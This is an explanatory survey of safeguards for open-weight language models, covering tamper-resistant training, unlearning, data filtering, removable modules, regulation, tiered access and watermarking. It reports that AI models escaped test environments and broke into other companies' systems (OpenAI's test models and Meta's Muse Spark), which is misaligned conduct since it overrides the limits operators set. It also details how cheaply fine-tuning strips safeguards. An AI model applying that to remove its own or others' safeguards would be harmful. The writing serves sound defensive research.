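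Tamirisa and colleagues also weakened their main claim. In the original abstract, reproduced in Aalto University's seminar announcement *Tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight LLMs*, they wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. In the revised paper, they changed this to hundreds. There they also cite a 2024 study by Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and others on how to evaluate such safeguards, and thank five of its authors for useful discussions, so outside criticism probably contributed to the change. They still maintain that their results show progress on tamper resistance is possible, which is a more modest claim than that TAR makes a model safe to release.

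A review of open-weight safeguards by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but independent testers had confirmed several hundred at best. Casper and colleagues list better tampering tests among the field's open problems. Developers have an incentive to stop looking for weaknesses once a safeguard passes their own tests, while an attacker who has downloaded the model can keep trying in private for as long as they like.

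TamperBench is meant to test models as such an attacker would. Hossain and colleagues used nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defenses. For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings and kept the one that did the most damage. They scored responses to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

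They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its earlier score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this condition, they would have overstated the danger. An unrestricted attack cut one model's score from 59 to 18 percent, and a model that damaged may comply with any request but is unlikely to give useful help.

At least one attack worked well on each of the 21 models, producing a score above 0.74. The worst scores for undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test, in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93.

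TAR was one of two defenses that helped at all. It reduced the Llama model's worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the version with TAR scored about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary version. Eight points of this difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it slightly reduced average harmfulness in one and had no effect on the other two.

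On Llama models, two other defenses reduced MMLU-Pro scores to 7 to 9 percent, no better than guessing, and harmfulness after an attack still averaged at least 0.70.

The defenses did better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and to training data that was only 2 percent harmful. After tuning, a defense called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model but only to 0.41 on another. This suggests some of these methods could protect against accidents, such as a company fine-tuning a model on data that contains a few harmful examples. Against a full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was still 0.82 or higher for every tuned defense, so these defenses, like car immobilizers, may work better against casual attempts than determined ones.

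TamperBench mainly measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it has the knowledge to do harm. A model that complies may give a convincing but wrong answer. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on refusals in open-weight models, but the benchmark doesn't directly test unlearning or models that never learned the hazardous material.

### Gradient sealing

A newer proposal is to make the model harder to teach. Fine-tuning uses a gradient to determine how much and in which direction to change each weight, so a weight with a gradient of zero doesn't change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* that ordinary unlearning changes a model's answers but leaves these gradients intact, so the model can easily relearn the forbidden subject.

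Their method begins with a rehearsal. The developer briefly fine-tunes a throwaway copy of the model on samples of the forbidden subject and records which of its internal gates become more active. A gate is a small unit that controls how much of a signal passes through. The developer then returns to the original model and trains it so that, on forbidden text, the inputs to those gates are strongly negative. In the models they used, a gate with a strongly negative input has a gradient close to zero. The penalty for a gate with input *x* is:

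(*x* − *τ*)² if *x* is above *τ*, and 0 otherwise

Here *τ* is a negative number that the developer chooses. With *τ* at −4, for example, an input of −1 gives a penalty of 9 and an input of −5 gives no penalty. The full method also suppresses answers about the forbidden subject and preserves performance on ordinary text.

In the reported WMDP results, sealing resisted fine-tuning better than no defense, but on biosecurity it was not clearly better than RMU. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on biosecurity texts, the sealed Zephyr-7B scored 34.13 percent, compared with 34.83 percent for RMU and 65.36 percent for the undefended model. The difference between sealing and RMU is about nine questions out of 1,270, which could easily be chance, and RMU did slightly better earlier in the attack. In cybersecurity, the sealed model scored 30.23 percent and the undefended model 43.83 percent.

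RMU's good result here is hard to reconcile with the 64.9 percent that Tamirisa and colleagues found after their attacks. They used a different model, and most of their attacks lasted 500 steps, while the attack on the sealed model ended after 150. The most likely explanation is that the newer attack was weaker. If so, we can't tell from it how well sealing would withstand the attacks that defeated RMU.

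Li, Wang and colleagues also tested whether sealing could stop models from learning facts about invented authors in a benchmark called TOFU. Sealing ranked first or second among the defenses in 34 of 36 comparisons, but even the best defense sometimes worked poorly. Without a defense, 90.92 percent of the forbidden text could be extracted from the largest Qwen model after five rounds of fine-tuning. Sealing reduced this to 45.08 percent when the developer had prepared with exactly the text the attacker would use. When the attacker used different facts about the same authors, the figure was 92.85 percent, no better than without a defense. The second result is more relevant because a developer can't know in advance which texts an attacker will choose.

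"Sealing" is also a strong word for what happened inside the model. In one model the researchers examined, the gates' response to training on forbidden text fell by only about 24 percent. After two rounds of harmless fine-tuning, three sealed models predicted ordinary text almost as well as undefended ones, so legitimate users could still adapt a sealed model.

### What legitimate users lose

Unlearning does the most damage to subjects close to the hazardous one. RMU left Zephyr-7B's scores in college biology and college computer science nearly intact but sharply lowered its scores in virology and computer security, even though the questions were introductory ones that a student might ask. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method "unlearns too much".

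Part of the cause was the choice of ordinary text used to show the model what to keep. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because training on texts too similar to the hazardous ones restored some of the knowledge the model was supposed to forget. The developer therefore has to give up some precision to make the unlearning more thorough. Li and colleagues didn't attempt unlearning in chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

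Conversational ability declines too, though RMU lowered scores by only 0.06 to 0.23 points on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of how well a model converses and follows instructions. The version of TAR that protects refusals reduced the Llama model's score from 8.1 to 6.3. The version that protects unlearning lowered accuracy on MMLU subjects outside the hazardous one by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Siddiqui and colleagues consider the amount of computing this kind of training requires prohibitive. Models trained to refuse harmful requests also sometimes turn down harmless ones that resemble them.

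Because defenders often need the same knowledge as attackers, Li and colleagues wrote questions mainly about offensive knowledge and left out subjects such as biosafety procedures. They also suggested that companies give the public an unlearned model and let approved security professionals and virologists use the original. This arrangement resembles the two tiers of denatured alcohol, but it requires the company to keep control of the original weights.

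Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, doubt that better methods could fully solve the problem. A capable model may work out a forbidden procedure from the harmless knowledge it keeps, so a developer who wants certainty has to remove more and more useful science. They think unlearning is most promising for privacy, where the aim is to remove particular records, such as one person's details, rather than a whole ability. They also warn that unlearning can weaken a model's other safeguards, and that combining several safety techniques can greatly reduce performance.

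This argument gets stronger as models get better at reasoning, but it is weaker for details that nobody can deduce, such as the result of a particular experiment. A model that has lost such details would have to get them from an outside source, and Barez and colleagues don't show that general knowledge could replace them. However, current methods seldom remove these details from the weights.

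## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model during training

If a developer never trains a model on a hazardous subject, there is no knowledge of it to hide or remove later. Anyone who wants the model to know the subject has to teach it, which should take more data and computing than restoring access to knowledge already in the weights. Deeb and Roger tested a model that had been trained to forget the years of certain events. When they retrained it on some of those years, it also recovered others, which it could not have done if it had never learned them.

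The usual method is pretraining data filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous documents before training begins. A person who wants to reverse it needs the model's weights and a good collection of documents on the missing subject. But the developer has to choose what to exclude before the most expensive stage of its work, and it can't remove any hazardous documents it missed without repeating that stage.

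### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models differed only in whether their training data included text related to biological weapons. Each trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a stage with more scientific and instructional material.

The full filter had two steps. First, a program searched every document for about 6,000 terms typical of the hazardous subject. Roughly nine documents in ten contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small AI classifier then decided which of the rest to exclude. The keyword search took little computing, and because it left so few documents for the classifier, the classifier used only 0.83 percent as much computing as the training.

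The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42 percent of documents in the main stage and 9.36 percent in the final one. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96 percent of the documents there.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biosecurity questions from the WMDP benchmark. Someone who knows no biology can score 46 percent on these by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never presented the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

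The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. However, *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, which led the work, reports slightly lower MMLU scores with the strictest filter. EleutherAI had expected more damage from deleting almost a tenth of the data, and concluded that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. This is a good result for the filter because an attacker could hardly have had better material than papers from the same body of research as the test questions. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps.

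The researchers also tested circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. Filtering therefore protects well against the accidental removal of a safeguard when a company retrains a model for its own purposes.

The models were weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50 percent on the original WMDP questions, so the filter had only a modest amount of knowledge to keep out. They add that other attacks might work better than theirs. EleutherAI calls the models resistant rather than robust, and hopes that resistance will be enough against people who lack data.

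The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, on the theory that a misinformed model would be harder to teach than an ignorant one, but this didn't improve on filtering alone. Other teams had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior. The researchers' explanation is that filtering works better for precise scientific facts, which come from a small number of documents that a developer can remove, than for insults, which require no specialist knowledge.

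AI companies have said they filter hazardous text too, but they rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to judge the effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The filtering reduced the model's advantage over guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent.

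### Hazardous text in the prompt

The main limitation of Deep Ignorance is that a filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each easy for a non-expert to answer after reading the summary of a particular paper. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given it, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and reason about them.

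This matters more when a model has a search tool, because it can then find the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if hazardous information is that easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. That is a fair answer for a single fact, but less convincing for a long technical paper that the person can't understand without help.

Circuit breaking worked better here because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the text comes from. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but every combination failed when the testers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

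### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only a few sentences are hazardous, and it misses hazardous sentences in mostly harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

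The classifier needed the text on both sides of each word because "virus", for example, can mean a disease or a computer program. In the most effective version, a blank marker replaced each medical token, and the model neither saw the original nor learned to predict it.

At the largest size, the resulting model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as models grew. Restoring the first model's ability to predict medical text took 13 times as many tokens as it did after RMU, compared with only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

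Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, even though a model ignorant of medicine might be expected to struggle to recognize them. After the same refusal training, the filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The model with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

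### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Protein language models provide some of the clearest evidence about how hard it is to recover knowledge kept out of training. Scientists write a protein as a string of letters, one per building block, and these models learn to fill in missing letters much as a chatbot learns to predict words. They help biologists understand and design proteins, but could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Developers typically release them with open weights.

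Only 1.4 percent of notable biological models, excluding general language models, have any safeguard, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes data filtering as the default precaution for models of genetic sequences.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without various sets of viral proteins in the training data. They found that filtering selectively limited performance on viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effects, and the researchers measured how well the rankings matched laboratory results, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. From the smallest model to the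 largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

The effect varied by viral family, however. Most of the lost performance was on retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models had performed best, and the loss for some other families was close to zero. Removing more data brought diminishing returns. In a model with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but had only 1.6 times the effect.

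Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, full recovery on the most expensive task took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI training. At $4 an hour, this cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size. At the same price per calculation, it was $1 to $1.50 for a model with 150 million parameters and about $14 to $15 for one with 650 million.

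Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone could reverse the Deep Ignorance filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues used two chips for about 17 hours to carry out four fine-tuning runs, so one of the longer runs would take close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after the attack, so full recovery might cost more, but even ten times as much would be only $500.

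The developer paid far more. The filtering run for Deep Ignorance occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, which at $4 an hour comes to:

80 × 36 × $4 ≈ $11,500

That adds little to the cost of training, but it is more than 200 times the estimated cost of the attack. Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is a substantial obstacle compared with earlier safeguards, but overcoming it costs little money.

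These dollar figures cover only computing. They assume that the person already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model, which Maiwald and colleagues say is not true of everyone. For protein models, the assumption about data is reasonable because most of the relevant data is public. For other subjects, finding and checking the right documents might cost much more than the computing, and O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents they removed. The figures could also be too high, because Maiwald and colleagues tested only one kind of attack and think cheaper ones may exist.

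An earlier study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), also found recovery cheap. It tested Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had excluded many viruses from its training data. Restoring parts of the missing ability took 0.72 to 28.9 hours on an H100, or about $3 to $116 at the same price. The study also found that the filtered model's activations already held some useful information about the excluded viruses.

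It is unclear how much recovery would cost for a much larger model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. The largest protein model, trained on about 315 billion tokens, therefore needed:

6 × 3 billion × 315 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ calculations

Recovery took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹, or about 0.4 percent of that. If the same share applied to a language model that cost $300 million to train, recovery would cost about $1.2 million, which would stop most individuals but not a government. But the share may change with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share.

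### Suppressing a subject throughout training

Filtering does not control how much a model will learn about a subject from the documents that remain. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the removed documents to train the model against the subject while the rest of its training continues.

In normal training, each step changes the weights in the direction that reduces the model's errors. DETER occasionally takes a step in the opposite direction on documents about the unwanted subject. In simplified form:

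ordinary step: new weights = old weights − rate × gradient

suppression step: new weights = old weights + *c* × rate × gradient

The developer chooses *c*, which sets the strength of suppression. Glarou and Jaggi took one suppression step after every 50 ordinary ones. They again used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text, then drew the suppression examples from the most medical twentieth.

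They measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The last three columns show how much worse each model answered questions than the unfiltered one, so a high number is desirable only for medicine.

| Method | Tokens needed to recover | Added error in medicine | Added error in biology | Added error in other subjects |
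|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. This advantage was only threefold in models with 113 million parameters and grew at each larger size, while RMU's stayed at about 1.4 times. DETER also damaged the models' knowledge of biology less than token filtering or RMU did, though more than document filtering did.

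In absolute terms, 2.09 million tokens is very little. By the same rule of thumb, fine-tuning a model of this size on that much text takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ calculations, which is roughly 40 seconds on one H100 and costs about 4 cents. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the amounts are small and that every method eventually failed. They have shown that a developer can multiply the cost of recovering the knowledge, and this will be more useful if the multiplier keeps growing in models that cost more to retrain.

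These numbers seem to contradict Deep Ignorance, in which filtered models withstood 305 million tokens, but the difference is probably due mainly to the tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted medical text, which a model can learn to do fairly well by picking up vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specific questions. On medical questions, the model trained with DETER still did worse than the filtered one when the fine-tuning ended, though no longer worse than the one with token filtering. The two studies also used models of different sizes, so their token counts are not directly comparable.

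### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering training data produces one model with one set of abilities. A company that wants to offer virology knowledge to some customers, cybersecurity knowledge to others and neither to the public has to train a separate model for each group. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

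GRAM adds a small module for each hazardous subject to every layer of the model. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module, but updates the general weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Training on ordinary text always updates the general weights, and sometimes a randomly chosen module is switched on so that the model learns to work with or without it. The developer can later delete any module, which removes most of what the model learned about that subject.

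Roland and colleagues tested four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run yields 16 configurations. Producing five of them by filtering would have taken five times as much computing. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting modules gave results close to those of filtering, and larger models lost more of their knowledge of the deleted subjects.

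GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training documents had no label. Filtering leaves unlabeled virology papers in the general data. In GRAM, the virology module has already specialized in such text and seems to absorb most of what the model learns from those papers. This helps in practice because no developer can label a large collection of documents perfectly.

The removal was limited in these small models. With half the labels missing, a GRAM model with its modules deleted predicted hazardous text as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, and a model trained on filtered data did as well as one 85 percent of the way through. Roland and colleagues suggest that in small models the ability to predict any text comes mostly from general knowledge of language, which would explain why the gap widens in larger ones.

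The GRAM researchers also tested recovery with only about half a million tokens per subject, which they describe as a limited adversary. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering did, but the protein study suggests that someone willing to spend $100 could recover much more. Nobody yet knows whether the later training that turns a model into a chatbot would weaken the separation between modules. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

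A method called REX is meant to add removable parts to a model that has already been trained. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied it to three open-weight "mixture of experts" models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. REX adds eight experts to each layer, steers hazardous text to them and trains the original experts to handle ordinary text without them. The developer deletes the new experts before releasing the model.

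In Qwen3.5, deleting the experts reduced the score on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 80.8 to 32.4 percent, and the MMLU score from 80.1 to 77.2. These figures make the separation look cleaner than it was, because REX also applies a round of RMU to whatever hazardous knowledge remains in the rest of the model. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the experts reduced the biosecurity score only from 79.4 to 64.3 percent. RMU then reduced it to 29.6, which was about 70 percent of the total drop. Since other researchers have easily reversed RMU, much of the removed knowledge may be recoverable.

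Jin and colleagues tested whether the removal lasted. After ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, the REX version of Qwen3.5 scored 42.8 percent, compared with 78.3 percent for a version with RMU alone. But the developer did this fine-tuning with the removable experts back in place, where they could absorb hazardous knowledge, and then deleted them again. A person who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts and would not want to protect the safeguard. REX therefore seems useful to a developer that wants to keep improving its own model, but unlike the test in Deep Ignorance, this one doesn't measure resistance to deliberate tampering.

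GRAM has a better chance of keeping hazardous knowledge out of the general weights because it starts separating that knowledge at the first training document. REX is cheaper to adopt because a company can apply it to a model it already has.

### What legitimate users lose

Data filtering has almost no effect on most users and mainly affects people who work on the excluded subject. A vaccine researcher who downloads a filtered protein model gets worse predictions about viruses, while a colleague who studies human enzymes would hardly notice. A virologist using a filtered language model can put the relevant papers in the prompt, or fine-tune the model for the same small sum that an attacker would pay. Being able to restore the knowledge so cheaply helps researchers who have the skill to do it, but it also weakens the safeguard.

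When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a model to restore its performance on viral proteins, it got slightly worse at other proteins, though the loss was tiny compared with the gain.

GRAM and REX avoid this problem for approved users, because the developer can give those users the complete model. For everyone else, removing biosecurity knowledge with REX did the most damage in related subjects, so medical students and nurses would notice the loss more than lawyers. Biology and health make up 15 percent of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the fall in scores.

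Removing hazardous knowledge can also weaken a model in subjects that seem unrelated. When Jin and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge from the Gemma 4 model, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.4 to 53.6 percent. Further fine-tuning reversed most of the loss, bringing the score back to 69.9 percent, but a developer that skipped this step would have released a model much worse at mathematics.

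These methods also create difficulties for the developer. In the main GRAM experiment, the modules in use made one part of each layer up to 10 percent larger, and Roland and colleagues warn that the extra complexity may discourage companies. With any of these methods, someone has to decide which documents count as hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that problem by using an existing benchmark, but a company would have to decide what to do with papers that are useful to both vaccine makers and weapon makers.

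### Knowledge too entangled to separate

Every method in this section relies on separating hazardous text from useful text. Viral proteins are a favorable case because scientists have already classified them by virus, and the models seemed to need data from a particular virus family to do well on it. When Maiwald and colleagues left out only some viruses, performance on the others hardly changed.

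Medicine and biology are harder to separate. All four methods in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison made the models worse at biology, which the researchers were trying to preserve. Filtering less would protect biology but leave more medicine in the model. Better classifiers should make fewer mistakes, but they can't help with a fact that belongs to both subjects. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to cleanly separate two abilities that overlap substantially.

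The hardest subjects may be those where the danger comes from skill rather than facts. Jin and colleagues reduced WMDP cybersecurity scores to between 26 and 30 percent, close to guessing, while lowering MMLU scores by less than three points. That suggests facts about hacking are fairly easy to separate from other facts. But finding a flaw in a program also takes a general ability to read code and work out what it will do, which programmers want from a model. None of these studies tested whether a model without the cybersecurity facts was worse at breaking into a computer.

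In scaling tests so far, filtering, DETER and GRAM all had stronger effects in larger models. But the largest language model in those tests had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. It is uncertain whether the trend continues at that size, because a larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from what it has learned about related subjects.

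## Access tiers, tracing and rules for open-weight models

Data filtering and tamper-resistant training cost developers money and can make their models less useful, so some developers won't use them unless they have to. As of early December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the California and New York laws on advanced models require developers to make open-weight models tamper-resistant. All three require developers to assess and manage serious risks but let them choose most of the methods.

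### What the laws require

The EU comes closest to requiring tamper resistance. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and gave the European Commission power to fine their developers from August 2026. Developers who publish a model under a free and open license are exempt from some paperwork unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, must test them against adversarial attacks and reduce the risks they find.

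The Act doesn't specify a technique or how difficult a safeguard must be to undo. The Commission's voluntary code of practice is more specific. Developers who sign it promise safeguards that are robust enough for the way they release the model, and the code gives fine-tuning as an example of an attack they may face. A signatory that published a dangerous model with easily removable safeguards would probably break this promise. But a signatory could also comply by showing that its model wasn't dangerous enough to need such safeguards.

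The US state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU figure. California's law, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under both laws, "deploying" a model includes making it available to modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts as deployment.

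Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must follow the framework, but they choose its safeguards. The framework must cover the security of "unreleased" weights, a duty that ends once the developer publishes them.

These laws could still discourage exaggerated claims about tamper resistance, because they bar developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These include unauthorized changes to a model's weights that cause death or injury. An open license normally authorizes changes, so stripping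 the safeguards from a published model might not count as an incident, though any catastrophic harm that followed would.

The July draft of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposed federal law introduced by Representative Obernolte, lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that can require a new risk assessment. A company that opened a previously closed model might therefore have to assess it again. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a licensed outside organization would also judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's benefits to outweigh it.

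An assessor applying that standard could reasonably ask how much it would cost to undo a model's safeguards. But the bill's strictest check applies only to large companies, so it would miss smaller developers that publish capable open-weight models.

The US government also reviews some models before release, but only if the developer agrees. President Trump ordered the review on June 2, 2026, in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order creates no mandatory license and does not mention open weights.

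The White House framework apparently covers only closed models, according to people briefed there in August (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). At about the same time, officials told companies that they were considering extending it to open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't check its terms.

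The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds, because the weeks before release are the last chance to act on a problem in an open model.

### Testing the worst version before release

A developer can also assume that somebody will remove a model's safeguards, and test before release how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it published the gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as well as training it to stop refusing.

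For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats while it could browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to write and run code in "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into practice systems. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. It might slightly increase the biological ability available from open-weight models, but the increase was not substantial. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

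This test is more useful for a release decision than a measure of refusals because it includes what a capable attacker might add, but it can't rule out that someone will find a better training method after release. The comparison with existing open models also allows danger to build up over a series of releases that each look like a small step. If each of ten releases were 5 percent more capable than the last (an invented figure), the tenth would be 63 percent more capable than the starting point (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

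OpenAI hoped its method would guide other developers, but there is little public evidence that it has become normal practice. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8. None of the sources discussed here describes a comparable worst-case test of these models. Their developers may have run such tests privately, but buyers and governments can't rely on results they haven't seen.

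The question also matters for American companies such as Meta. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, recounts that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems, because an outside testing company had misconfigured the test system. Meta disclosed this on August 5, about four weeks after making the model publicly available, and planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy argues that Meta's intention to give the new model away is no reason to test it less rigorously.

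### Fuller models for verified users

The WMDP researchers suggested giving the public a restricted model and approved specialists the full one. This two-tier arrangement requires the provider to verify its users.

The provider would first check an applicant's identity, using an official document or an account at a known institution, and then their purpose. A virologist might show a laboratory's safety approval, while a security tester might show written permission from the owner of the system they plan to attack. The provider would link the approved level of access to the person's account. A model built with GRAM, for example, could answer with its virology module on and its cybersecurity module off. Since someone may share an account or lie about their work, the provider would also have to monitor how people use their access and withdraw it if necessary.

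These checks leave the provider with a sensitive list of who studies dangerous viruses and which companies are testing their defenses. Users also have to send their work to somebody else's computers. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that lawyers and investigators use open-weight models when data cannot leave their own systems, for instance because it is classified or legally privileged. Better identity checks wouldn't help these users because they need their own copy of the model.

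Verification also excludes people who have a good purpose but can't prove it, such as independent researchers or scientists at a small foreign university. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 10 of them are malicious. If the provider catches nine of the 10 but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the others, it turns away:

9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500 legitimate users

That is about 55 legitimate users for each malicious one. The percentages are invented, but when very few applicants are malicious, most of the people that even a fairly accurate check rejects will be honest. This may be acceptable for knowledge that could help someone start a pandemic, but not for ordinary programming advice. An appeals process would reduce the harm, though some users don't have time for one.

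In a case described by Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals of hacking requests for the test. The people defending Hugging Face needed help quickly, but they were using commercial models that restricted the abilities the work required.

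The firm concludes that restricting defenders' tools can reduce safety more than it improves it. The incident supports approving security teams before an emergency, but it is weaker evidence for giving everyone, including attackers, the same abilities. The firm favors tiered access with real accountability over having to choose between unrestricted local models and a provider that can reduce a model's abilities without notice.

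These access controls depend on keeping the full weights secret. A provider can check a user's account before a hosted model answers, but anyone who downloads or steals the weights can run them without an account. Publishing a restricted version and hosting the full one is safer than publishing the full model, because the public file lacks the hazardous modules. The protection then depends on how much it costs to teach the public model what is missing, which was under $100 in some of the filtering experiments.

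### Tracing outputs and modified models

After people download a model, investigators may try to trace whether it generated a particular text or which original a modified copy came from. Tracing does not remove the model's hazardous abilities. Like a gas odorant, it can only reveal a problem, and someone must then be able to respond.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output. In one common method for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two equal lists before each word, and the program slightly favors words from one of them. Someone with the key can count the favored words later. An ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100, with a standard deviation of:

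√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1

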